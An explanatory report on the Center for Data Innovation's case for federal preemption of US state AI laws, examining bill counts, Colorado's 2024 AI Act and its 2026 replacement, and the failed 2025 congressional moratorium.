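# The Center for Data Innovation on federal preemption of US state AI laws

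## What is the Center for Data Innovation, and what does federal preemption mean?

The Center for Data Innovation researches data and AI policy and is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. The Center wants Congress to set a single national framework for AI and to override most US state laws written specifically for AI. Lawyers call such an override federal preemption. Congress has considered several versions since 2025 but had enacted none as of early December 2026.

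### The Center and its parent

The Center for Data Innovation has staff in Washington, London and Brussels. According to its *About the Center* page, it aims to promote policies that "maximize the benefits of data-driven innovation" in government and business.

ITIF, founded in 2006, is a nonprofit with several such centers, on subjects from clean energy to the life sciences. The Center's position on state AI laws follows fairly directly from ITIF's published first principles. One is that innovation is "almost always a force for good." Another is that a firm should not face different legal requirements merely because it operates digitally. Someone who holds both views will tend to think that laws against discrimination already cover discriminatory algorithms, and will want a special reason before adding a law about algorithms.

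Daniel Castro founded the Center and in 2025 was both its director and a vice president of ITIF. Before joining ITIF in 2007, he audited federal agencies' computer security at the Government Accountability Office. ITIF (2026) announced that he succeeded ITIF's founder, Robert Atkinson, as its president on May 4, 2026. The announcement describes his job at the Center in the past tense, but ITIF's *Daniel Castro* page, which lists his articles up to November 2026, still lists him as the Center's director.

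Hodan Omaar, a senior policy manager, wrote the Center's first statement on the 2025 moratorium, the proposal to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. ITIF's *Hodan Omaar* page now lists Omaar as a former employee, and its *Data Innovation* page lists Michelle Lopes Maldonado as the Center's associate director of AI policy.

Corporations, foundations and individuals fund ITIF, including the Center. ITIF's *Our Supporters* page lists about 60 donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, five of them foundations. The donors include Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, as well as AT&T, Pfizer, Walmart and the railroad Norfolk Southern. Some donors build the AI models that state laws would regulate, so they have a stake in federal preemption. The page does not list the amount each donor gave or separate money for the Center from money for ITIF's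 other work.

According to doc.surf's encyclopedia-style entry *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation*, ITIF "has attracted controversy for its affiliations with various technology companies." This general remark is far from evidence that any donor dictated a position. ITIF says its internal code of ethics rests partly on editorial independence, and it discloses the types of supporter it has. *Fragmented AI Laws Will Slow Federal IT Modernization in the US* (Castro, 2025), which defends the moratorium, includes an author's note that lists corporations among ITIF's supporters. Corporate support is a reason to check the Center's arguments carefully, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

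### How preemption works

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law prevail over state law when the two conflict, but it does not define which subjects Congress may legislate on. Congress's authority to legislate on AI comes mainly from the Commerce Clause, which gives it power over trade between the states.

*Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) describes how federal law displaces state law. A state law can be preempted because it conflicts with a federal one, or because Congress meant federal law to govern the whole field. In express preemption, Congress writes into the statute that states may not enforce certain laws. Frazier and Thierer both favor limits on state AI laws, but this part of their account is standard legal doctrine. Judges must still interpret express clauses, and courts often presume that Congress did not mean to displace the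 states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless it made that purpose clear. Lawyers dispute how far this presumption applies to express clauses. Where it does apply, a vague clause may preempt less than its sponsors hoped.

A preemption clause can make federal law a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. In 2026, Illinois legislators passed a bill that, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026), requires independent audits of certain large AI developers. If Congress then required the same developers to publish safety plans but did not require audits, the Illinois audits would continue under a floor, while under a ceiling they would stop and developers anywhere in the country would only have to publish safety plans.

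Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026. The bill covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its original text would have set something like a ceiling on state law. As described in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan released an outline, without full text, that would make the bill a floor and let more protective state laws survive.

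Only a federal ceiling makes the rules uniform, because under a floor each of the fifty states may add its own requirements. But a ceiling also prevents states from giving people more protection than Congress could agree on. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a December 1, 2026, panel in Washington where the two sides met. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, wanted one consistent standard for all 50 states. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave direct conflicts between state and federal law to ordinary conflict preemption.

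A moratorium stops states from enforcing certain laws for a set period, without necessarily replacing them with a federal rule. The 2025 moratorium was of this kind. Frazier and Thierer point to precedents from the early internet. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 barred states from blocking companies that wanted to offer telecommunications services, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 banned discriminatory taxes on online commerce. They write that Congress did not create a new regime to replace the one it displaced in either case. Drugs and medical devices follow the other model, in which federal standards enforced by the Food and Drug Administration override differing state requirements.

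The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft of June 2026, would combine a federal framework with a three-year preemption of some state laws, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). At the December panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, objected to a three-year clause, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

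The 2025 moratorium would have spared generally applicable laws, meaning laws that apply whether or not anyone uses AI. A state ban on lending discrimination, for example, applies whether an algorithm or a loan officer rejects the applicant. A state law that required bias tests only from lenders who use AI would be AI-specific, and a moratorium would suspend it. A moratorium can also suspend only part of a statute. In an example from Frazier and Thierer, a privacy law covering all businesses would stay in force, while an amendment requiring impact assessments only from companies that use AI models could be blocked.

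### How many state AI laws there are

Supporters of preemption call the differing state laws a patchwork, and they usually begin by citing the number of state AI bills. Castro (2025) wrote in *Congress Should Preempt Onslaught of State AI Laws* that legislators had introduced more than 550 AI bills by March 2025. About two weeks later, Omaar, in *A Moratorium on State AI Regulation Would Boost U.S. AI Competitiveness*, put the year's total at over a thousand.

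The Center's two figures more likely come from trackers that define an AI bill differently than from a doubling in the number of bills over the spring. In the same week as Omaar's statement, the National Conference of State Legislatures, which opposed the moratorium, still counted about 550 bills (NCSL, 2025).

MultiState, a firm that follows legislation for clients, has a very broad idea of it. As MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) explains, its count takes in study committees, education budgets, driverless cars and facial recognition, and even "right to compute" bills. New York legislators often introduce the same proposal as two companion bills, and MultiState counts both as introduced. The firm's totals for the whole of 2025, in MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, are 1,208 bills introduced and 144 enacted. (Its figures also suggest a slip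 in Castro's article, which gives more than 450 bills for 2023. MultiState has fewer than 200 for that year and 635 for 2024.)

Other trackers are narrower. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers bills that could directly or indirectly affect AI in the private sector. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) reports NCSL's private-sector tally, and the two tallies differ by a factor of nearly three. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) gives New York University's count of enacted laws, with data center laws counted separately.

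| Count for 2025 | What it covers | Introduced | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState, full year | Anything AI-related | 1,208 | 144 |
| CCIA, via Broadband Breakfast | State AI bills, as of November | 1,134 | 131 |
| NCSL, via IAPP | Private-sector AI bills | 589 | not given |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills that could affect private-sector AI, as of October | 210 | not given |
| New York University, via Brennen | AI laws, without data centers | not given | 159 |

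Many of the bills in the larger totals are not the kind the Center objects to. University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* sorted a preliminary set of state bills by theme and found that the most common theme, with 223 bills, was the public sector's own governance of AI. In his article, Castro treats state rules on AI in public education and local government as appropriate.

Most bills also fail to pass, though the rate varies considerably by state. In the five most common topic areas, New York considered 76 bills and passed relatively few, while Texas considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter, according to AEI's *More Than 1000 AI Bills Later*. Of the 144 laws that MultiState counted, 67 restrict deepfakes. Only 28 place duties on private developers, who build AI systems, or deployers, who use them in their business. That is one such law for every 43 bills introduced,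 and most of the 28 apply to a single industry or use.

These numbers show that "over a thousand bills" is a poor measure of what companies must obey. They don't refute the Center's complaint, though, because one broad law in a large state can matter more than fifty narrow ones. For example, every tally counts California's SB 53 as a single law, although it requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks.

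Legislators introduced more bills in 2026 than in 2025, but by midyear they had enacted slightly fewer. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) listed 1,561 bills in 45 states by March, already more than in all of 2025. NCSL's tracker showed just over 800 in the same month, according to Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). Later in the year, as most legislatures were finishing their work, Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) put the session's total at more than 1,500. Comparisons between the two years are uncertain because 23 states let unfinished bills from 2025 carry over into 2026, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, and a tracker may or may not count those again.

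In the most recent national count, Brennen found that 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, down from 121 laws in 39 states at the same point in 2025. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have deterred some states, but found no simple pattern by party or by the federal broadband money at stake. The total for 2026 will be higher than 109 because ten of the states without a new AI law, including California, were still in session in July. CCIA reported in December that California had enacted several bills on chatbots and digital replicas.

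Castro argues that Congress should preempt state laws that impose broad requirements on how companies develop and use AI, because such laws reach beyond the state's borders and make it nearly impossible for companies to operate nationally. Under this proposal, states would still regulate clearly local matters. Congress would rely on the laws that already apply to AI and add narrow ones only for specific harms that those laws miss.

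## What harm does the Center say differing state laws do, and does Colorado bear it out?

### The scale argument

Castro's economic argument starts from the premise that an AI system costs a great deal to develop but very little to supply to one more user. In the May 2025 article, which is mainly about federal technology purchasing, he argues that policies that restrict the market for such a product raise its average cost per user. Prices may then rise, fewer people may get access, and companies have less incentive to innovate.

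The average cost per user is the fixed cost divided by the number of users, plus the marginal cost. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system costs $100 million to develop and $1 to supply to each user. With 10 million users, the average cost is $11. If the developer withdraws from states with 2 million of those users, the average cost rises to $13.50, because the $100 million is divided among only 8 million users.

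The arithmetic is correct, but the example assumes that the developer loses a fifth of its users. Colorado has less than 2 percent of the US population, so leaving only Colorado would add about 20 cents to the price. The example also assumes that leaving is cheaper than complying. At a price of $11, the 2 million lost users would have brought in $20 million more than it costs to serve them, so the developer would give them up only if compliance cost more than that.

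Castro himself mentions that companies could instead adapt their products to the most restrictive state's rules. The developer in the example would then keep all 10 million users and add the cost of compliance to its fixed costs. If compliance cost $2 million, the average cost per user would be $11.20. Compliance would have to cost $25 million to raise the average as much as losing 2 million users would. For a company that follows the strictest rules everywhere, the number of state laws matters less than the cost of complying with the strictest ones. Whether that cost is worth paying depends on what the rules prevent, such as wrongful refusals of loans or jobs, which the scale argument leaves out.

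A company can't comply with every state's law by following the strictest rules if one state requires what another forbids. Castro's *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong* (November 2025) warns of "50 conflicting rulebooks." His clearest example is hypothetical, with liberal and conservative states each trying to dictate how chatbots discuss abortion or race. Many existing differences are milder. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Little tech braces for impact of state AI law patchwork* (2025) contrasts Colorado's 2024 law, which covered discriminatory effects, with a Texas law that requires discriminatory intent. A company that met Colorado's standard would usually meet Texas's too.

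Castro's May article cites facial recognition as evidence that scale matters. He writes that developers cut error rates across demographic groups because they had a unified market, and that different standards in every state would have held them back. But Illinois has restricted how companies collect face scans since 2008, so the technology improved without a fully unified market.

Measured compliance costs would settle much of this, but none of Castro's three articles on preemption gives a dollar figure. Crenshaw (2026) writes in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Colorado's government hasn't supplied one for its newest rules either, and asks the state to publish a quantitative analysis. Crenshaw wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that wants more time to comply. Colorado's legislators budgeted $46,190 and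 0.4 of a full-time job for the state's own work under the new law, but that doesn't include what companies will spend.

### Out-of-state effects, small firms and China

The Center objects that state AI laws reach beyond the state's borders, partly in reply to people who call the states "laboratories of democracy." Castro accepts state experiments in schools, housing and transportation, but not with AI models that companies distribute nationally, because one state could undermine the development and use of AI in others. He adds, in the first of the three articles, that there are too few AI policy experts to cover hundreds of state debates at once.

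Colorado offers some support for the claim that a state's AI laws have effects beyond its borders. Its laws apply only to companies doing business in the state, but the law firm Mintz, in *Colorado’s Not Finished Regulating AI*, its guide to the 2026 replacement law, expects that developers elsewhere may choose to comply because their Colorado customers will need the documentation. Providing those documents doesn't change how a hiring tool treats applicants in Ohio, though. The 2024 law could have affected those applicants, because it made developers responsible for foreseeable discrimination, and a developer that altered its model for Colorado would probably have sold the altered version everywhere.

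The Center's argument about small firms uses the same arithmetic, because compliance is also largely a fixed cost. If a law costs $2 million to comply with, a firm with 10 million users pays 20 cents per user and a firm with 100,000 users pays $20 per user. Castro concedes that large technology companies would benefit from national rules, but says they can hire hundreds of lawyers, while small and mid-sized innovators "get crushed."

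People who represent small firms agree. Kara Lowe, who heads the KC Tech Council in Kansas City, told S&P Global Market Intelligence that the device maker Garmin has an entire compliance team for data privacy and AI issues, which not every company can afford. Morgan Stevens of the App Association, a trade group for small and medium-sized tech companies, called the risk of disruption high but acknowledged that the full economic impact "remains uncertain." Both are interested parties and neither gives figures, but the mechanism they describe is plausible.

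State legislators can reduce the effect with exemptions. Colorado's 2024 law excused most deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from its heaviest paperwork if they used the system as its developer intended and didn't train it on their own data. The law had no such exemption for small developers. California's new rules on automated decisions apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue.

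Castro's last claim is that differing state laws help China. His first article contrasts China's centralized strategy with a fragmented American market that bogs down startups and established companies alike. By November he was writing that 50 rulebooks would hand "global leadership to China." This argument holds only if state laws raise costs, those costs noticeably slow American developers, and Chinese developers gain as a result. Castro doesn't estimate any of these effects. Colorado's 2024 law is also a weak example, because it dealt with decisions about jobs, loans and housing. It exempted most research and testing done before a system's release, and most AI that the federal government buys.

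### Whether state laws are converging

One reply to the Center is that the patchwork of state laws is mostly hypothetical, because states copy one another. Knapp (2026), in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, argues that a few large states are setting a "de-facto national standard." California's SB 53, which requires incident reports and safety frameworks, came first. Illinois then enacted an AI accountability law that built on efforts in California and New York. Knapp works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which advocates state and federal AI safety laws. His examples suggest that state laws on the most advanced models are converging, though one example, a New York law on AI-generated performers in advertisements, is largely unrelated to the others.

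Laws on automated decisions have converged less. Colorado's replacement law and California's rules both apply from January 1, 2027, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026) finds "vastly different thresholds" between them in *A view from DC*. California's rules apply when a system substantially replaces human judgment. Colorado's law requires only that the system's output materially influence the decision. If a bank's software scores loan applicants, and a trained loan officer reviews each score, looks at the other evidence and can overrule the score, California's rules would not cover the software, but Colorado's law probably would.

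Colorado and California cover many of the same subjects, including lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Colorado also covers insurance and essential government services, but California requires a more detailed notice in advance and, with exceptions, either a way to opt out or a human appeal. Neither state is therefore stricter in every respect. A company that wanted a single national policy would have to combine Colorado's broader scope with California's notices and opt-outs. It could do this because the rules don't contradict each other, but it would cost more than following either state's rules alone.

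State privacy laws suggest that this mixture could last. According to Mintz, most of the comprehensive privacy laws that states have enacted since 2021 let people object to profiling that leads to important decisions about them, an idea that legislators took from European law. The details still vary, as do the data-breach laws that every state now has. States are therefore unlikely to write fifty unrelated rulebooks, which supports the convergence reply, but companies would still have to track the differences that the Center complains about.

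### Colorado's 2024 law

The Center has repeatedly cited Colorado as an example of a state going too far. The Colorado AI Act (*Senate Bill 24-205*) was the first broad state law on the use of AI in important decisions. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a decision about someone's education, employment, finances, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services.

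Developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. They also had to tell deployers what the system was for, what kinds of data had trained it, how they had tested it and what its limitations were. If a developer learned that its system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and the deployers it knew of.

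Deployers also owed reasonable care. An employer that used AI to rank job applicants would have needed a risk-management program and an impact assessment at least once a year, and would have had to tell applicants about the system before the decision. Rejected applicants could have learned the main reasons, corrected wrong data and appealed, with human review where technically feasible. Only the attorney general could have enforced the law.

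The legislators defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of traits such as race, age, sex or disability. Marking an applicant down for being over 50 would be differential treatment. A rule that looks neutral, such as penalizing gaps in employment, could have a differential impact if it rejects far more women than men.

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 but had reservations about its effect on innovation, Rice writes in *SB 189*, a comparison of the old and new laws for the Future of Privacy Forum.

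Castro objects to Colorado's law in his answer to question 12 of the November article, on whether preemption is really meant to stop conservative states from passing laws against "woke AI." He calls the law a good example of rigid "fairness" or "differential treatment" mandates, which he says "inevitably push developers to over-correct for fear of complaints." He thinks such rules leave bias in place and encourage companies to censor anything controversial.

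"Rigid" is a poor description of the statute. The Colorado General Assembly set no fairness score or quota, and the word "unlawful" limited the definition to treatment and effects that existing law prohibited. Companies had to take reasonable care but did not have to guarantee a result. If the attorney general sued, a company that had followed the statute's procedures started with a presumption in its favor.

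The censorship claim has even less support in the text, because the law's main duties concerned decisions about people and had little to do with what chatbots say. The nearest thing to a speech rule was an exemption for chatbots whose use policies prohibit "discriminatory or harmful" content. A company would have lost little by ignoring that condition, though it does sound like pressure to restrict content, because the exemption was available only to chatbots that were not a substantial factor in an important decision, and those weren't high-risk in the first place. Legislators also wrote that the law imposed no obligation that would adversely affect free speech.

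Castro's argument about caution is stronger. A company that must check for foreseeable discrimination every year, and report any it finds to the attorney general, might drop an accurate tool or adjust its scores more than the law requires. Some lawyers read the law as stricter than its text. One told S&P Global Market Intelligence that it prohibited AI tools whose decisions have a discriminatory impact, and a company given that advice would have had good reason to over-correct. The law also exempted systems used solely to widen an applicant pool for diversity, so it treated one kind of correction as safe. Over-correction was a reasonable worry, but Castro's "inevitably" goes too far, especially since the state never enforced the law.

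### How Colorado replaced the law

The law's main duties were to take effect on February 1, 2026. Negotiations over changes to the law failed in 2025, and that August legislators postponed the start date to June 30, 2026. Polis convened a working group in October, and in March 2026 it unanimously recommended a narrower law.

Meanwhile, federal pressure was growing. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump criticized the Colorado law as "excessive State regulation" and told agencies to challenge state AI laws, according to *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026). On April 9, 2026, the AI developer xAI sued Colorado in federal court. Two weeks later, the Justice Department joined the case against the state. The state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court ordered a halt on April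 27.

Accounts of that order differ. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, counts it as a first win for the Justice Department's new AI Litigation Task Force in a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation. Scace (2026) calls it a temporary restraining order in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Mintz describes it as a pause that xAI, Colorado and the United States had agreed to, which would mean the judge did not have to decide whether the law was constitutional.

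According to Digital Policy Alert, legislators took up the replacement, SB 189, on May 1 and passed it on May 12. Polis signed it on May 14. The bill had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Its lead Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, had also sponsored the 2024 law. The signed text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, removes most of the 2024 law's duties to prevent discrimination but keeps most of its duties to inform people.

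| Subject | 2024 law | SB 189 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Removed |
| Risk-management program and yearly impact assessment | Most deployers | Removed |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Removed |
| Developer's documentation for deployers | Detailed | Shorter |
| Notice before a decision | Given directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
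| Explanation after an adverse decision | Main reasons and the AI's part | The decision and the system's part, within 30 days |
| Human review of an adverse decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Correcting violations | A defense for companies that found and fixed their own | Usually 60 days after a notice, until 2030 |

SB 189 also drops the exemption for small deployers, but that exemption covered only duties that the new law abolishes for everyone. Small deployers do now have to keep records for three years.

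In one respect, the new law moves toward the Center's position that existing laws should deal with discrimination. It relies on Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law and divides fault between developers and deployers according to their share in the violation. But it still requires companies to give notices and keep records because they use automated tools, and the Center opposes these AI-specific duties.

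Lawyers already disagree about how far the new law reaches. Mintz reads the "materially influence" test as broader than the old "substantial factor" test, while Rice reads it as narrower. Rice's reading seems to fit the signed text better. Under the 2024 law, an output only had to assist in a decision and be capable of altering the outcome. Now it must be more than a trivial factor and must also affect the outcome. Mintz's summary joins these two conditions with "or," but the statute uses "and." Companies still have to plan around this sort of uncertainty, which is part of what the Center complains about.

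SB 189 applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay that date, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave it as January 1. The attorney general's detailed rules were still in draft in October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups objected to the short time for compliance and to possible conflicts with existing laws. Crenshaw asked for 12 months after the final rules. The attorney general has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw points out that this doesn't bind future enforcement decisions.

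The timeline favors the view that Colorado corrected itself. Before Trump's order, legislators had postponed the law and Polis had convened the working group, which published its proposal before xAI sued. But the state's own negotiations had failed once, and legislators passed the replacement only after a court had halted enforcement. Federal pressure may well have made them act faster, and it continued after the repeal. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a Trump administration proposal in July 2026 still singled out the 2024 law.

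For two years, Colorado made companies watch, and perhaps prepare for, duties that it then abolished, and they now have a few months to prepare for different ones. The Center has a fair point here, but the harm is much smaller than the scale argument predicts. Castro names no company that left Colorado or raised its prices because of the law. Moving the decision to a higher level of government would not prevent such mistakes either. Castro writes that the European Union is "scrambling to unwind" parts of its AI law because it went too far, too fast. A mistake by Congress would likewise apply in every state at once.

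On balance, Colorado is better evidence that a state can fix its own overly burdensome law than that state laws do lasting economic damage. SB 189 should be a better test, since companies will actually have to follow it. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the state has brought and how often it gave companies time to correct violations. Those reports will show how strictly Colorado enforces the law, but the state doesn't have to measure what companies spend to comply.

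## Why did the Center back the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, and what did opponents answer?

In May 2025, House Republicans proposed suspending most state AI laws for ten years, including Colorado's, which was due to take effect about nine months later. The Center supported the proposal from the first day of committee work. It argued that a pause would let Congress set a national direction before the differences between states became permanent. Opponents replied that the bill did not require Congress to set any rules.

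### What the bill would have done

The moratorium was one section of *HR 1*, a huge budget bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. The definition of automated decision systems covered any process derived from statistical modeling or data analytics that issues a score or recommendation to materially influence a human decision, so an ordinary credit score would probably have counted.

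The House exempted state laws to the extent that breaking them carries a criminal penalty. It also exempted laws that make AI easier to deploy, for example by removing legal obstacles. These laws could impose requirements on AI, such as rules on design or documentation, only if the requirements came from federal law or from a generally applicable law that treats comparable non-AI systems the same way.

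Supporters said the moratorium would leave generally applicable laws alone. Representative Jay Obernolte told a House hearing that states could keep enforcing consumer protection laws that don't target AI specifically, IAPP reported. The text was less clear, because the House joined the conditions of the second exemption with "and." Read literally, the exemption would not have covered a law against lending discrimination, because such a law's main purpose isn't to help companies deploy AI. States could have enforced it only if judges decided that it didn't regulate AI in the first place, which they might well have done, but probably only after lawsuits.

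### From the House to the 99–1 vote

The House Energy and Commerce Committee took up the bill on May 13. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, called the moratorium a "giveaway to big tech" and tried to remove it but failed, according to DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025). The House passed the whole bill by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, so one switched vote would have defeated it. StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back on federal proposal to limit AI regulation* reports that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no.

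Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, so states that enforced AI laws risked losing funds. Senators disputed how much states could lose. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a report for the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the wording probably put the entire $42.5 billion broadband program at risk. In late June the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, ruled that the condition could apply only to $500 million in new money, according to the Brennan Center's *Congress Shouldn’t Stop States from Regulating AI* (2025).

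Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium from the start, then negotiated a five-year version with Cruz that had exceptions for laws on children's online safety and on people's images and voices. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that she abandoned the deal within a day. One problem was that the exceptions protected only laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, predicted that social media companies would use that phrase against any attempt to restrain them.

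On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican, voted to keep it, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz also voted to strike the moratorium once the deal had collapsed. Alvarez, an opponent, concedes that it failed because of its drafting and the budget procedure, not because nearly every senator rejects the idea. Still, the opposition was broad and included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025).

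### The Center's case and the $500 million

On the day the committee met, Omaar called restraint the most powerful AI policy Congress could enact. Omaar argued that a pause on state AI laws would prevent fragmentation and that existing laws were flexible enough to govern AI. Omaar also argued that the United States should show other countries a credible alternative to the European Union's AI rules, so that they would not adopt rules that disadvantaged American companies.

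Omaar's statement combines two reasons for a pause that don't fit together easily. One is that Congress needs time to write national rules, which would make the moratorium a temporary measure until those rules are in place. The other is that existing laws are enough and new ones would be premature, which would leave Congress little to write and make the moratorium itself the policy, as opponents feared.

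By May 30, when Castro wrote his article on federal technology purchasing, the immediate obstacle to the moratorium was procedural. Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster. A budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, but it must be limited to spending, revenue and the federal debt. Under the Byrd Rule, any senator can object to a provision that is extraneous to the budget, including one whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to its policy effect. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, and Republicans had 53 seats.

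The House had put the moratorium in the same section as $500 million for modernizing federal IT with commercial AI. Obernolte called it "a necessary term and condition" of spending that money, and Castro argued that the two were economically connected. Federal law directs agencies to prefer commercial products over custom-built software, so if state laws raise developers' costs or shrink the commercial market, agencies pay more for worse tools. Castro's main example is the Department of Veterans Affairs, which uses commercial AI to improve cancer detection and buys many of its tools from companies operating in California and Colorado.

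The argument is reasonable as economics, but it doesn't connect the moratorium to the $500 million. The House allowed that money to be spent only "within the Department of Commerce," so none of it could have bought tools for the departments of Veterans Affairs, Homeland Security, Defense or Energy, which Castro gives as examples. Colorado's law already exempted most AI that the federal government buys. The moratorium would also have suspended laws about products that agencies don't use, such as software that sets apartment rents.

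Castro does not estimate how much state laws would add to the government's costs. If they raised the price of commercial AI by 5 percent, to use an invented figure, the $500 million would buy about $24 million less over nine years. That effect is budgetary, but it seems incidental beside a ten-year suspension of laws in every state. The parliamentarian let a narrower moratorium stay in the bill, News From The States reported, but by then Cruz had made it a condition on money for the states. Castro's procurement argument was unrelated to that condition.

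On the day of the Senate vote, Castro called the result a major setback in ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025) and asked Congress to take up the moratorium again as a standalone bill. Such a bill avoids the Byrd Rule but generally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore support from Democrats. In September, Representative Baumgartner introduced one, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), which combined a temporary moratorium with a requirement for a federal action plan.

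### The second attempt, in November 2025

Republican leaders preferred to attach preemption to a bill that Congress had to pass. On November 17, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said they were considering using the annual defense bill, and President Trump endorsed the idea the next day, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Castro published his 15 answers to objections that month.

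The provision's text was still unclear even after Republicans had given up on adding it to the defense bill, Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) noted. Castro was therefore defending preemption in general, while opponents attacked something like the summer's moratorium. The National Association of Attorneys General sent Congress a letter in which the attorneys general of 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories opposed a blanket ban. On December 2, Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Trump signed his executive order on state AI laws later that month.

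### Whether past preemption came with federal rules

Castro begins his answers by calling preemption routine. He writes that Congress does it for airline safety, food labeling and interstate trucking, and that nobody wants a plane to face different rules in each state it flies over. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reviewed several such cases and found that when Congress preempted state rules, it typically replaced them with federal ones. The table compares their cases with the internet tax law that Frazier and Thierer cite as a precedent.

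| Subject | What Congress displaced | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Airspace, 1958 | State flight rules | National rules under a new federal agency |
| Car emissions, 1967 | State standards, except California's | National standards |
| Airline fares and routes, 1978 | State rules on rates, routes and services | Lighter federal regulation than before |
| Food labels, around 1990 | Differing state labels | Tough national labels, which states could enforce |
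| Genetically modified food, 2016 | Vermont's labeling law and any like it | A far weaker national standard |
| Internet taxes, 1998 | Certain state taxes | Nothing |
| The 2025 moratorium (not enacted) | Most AI-specific state laws | Nothing |

Airline safety and food labeling are poor precedents for the moratorium, because Congress wrote national rules for both. The 1978 airline law and the 1998 internet law are better precedents, since in both Congress stopped the states from regulating and left more to the market, but they were much narrower. Alvarez points out that the internet law dealt with one well-defined activity, taxation, whereas the moratorium would have reached AI in hiring, health care, housing and elections. The airline law let airlines set their own fares but left federal safety rules in place.

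Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Gross in *U.S. House Republicans aim to ban state-level AI laws for 10 years* that "the complete lack of any regulatory structure" behind the preemption struck him as new. Castro answers, under question 5, that preemption means "one set of rules," and he cites the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law against sharing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. That law covers a single harm. The moratorium would have left most of what the states regulate to existing laws alone.

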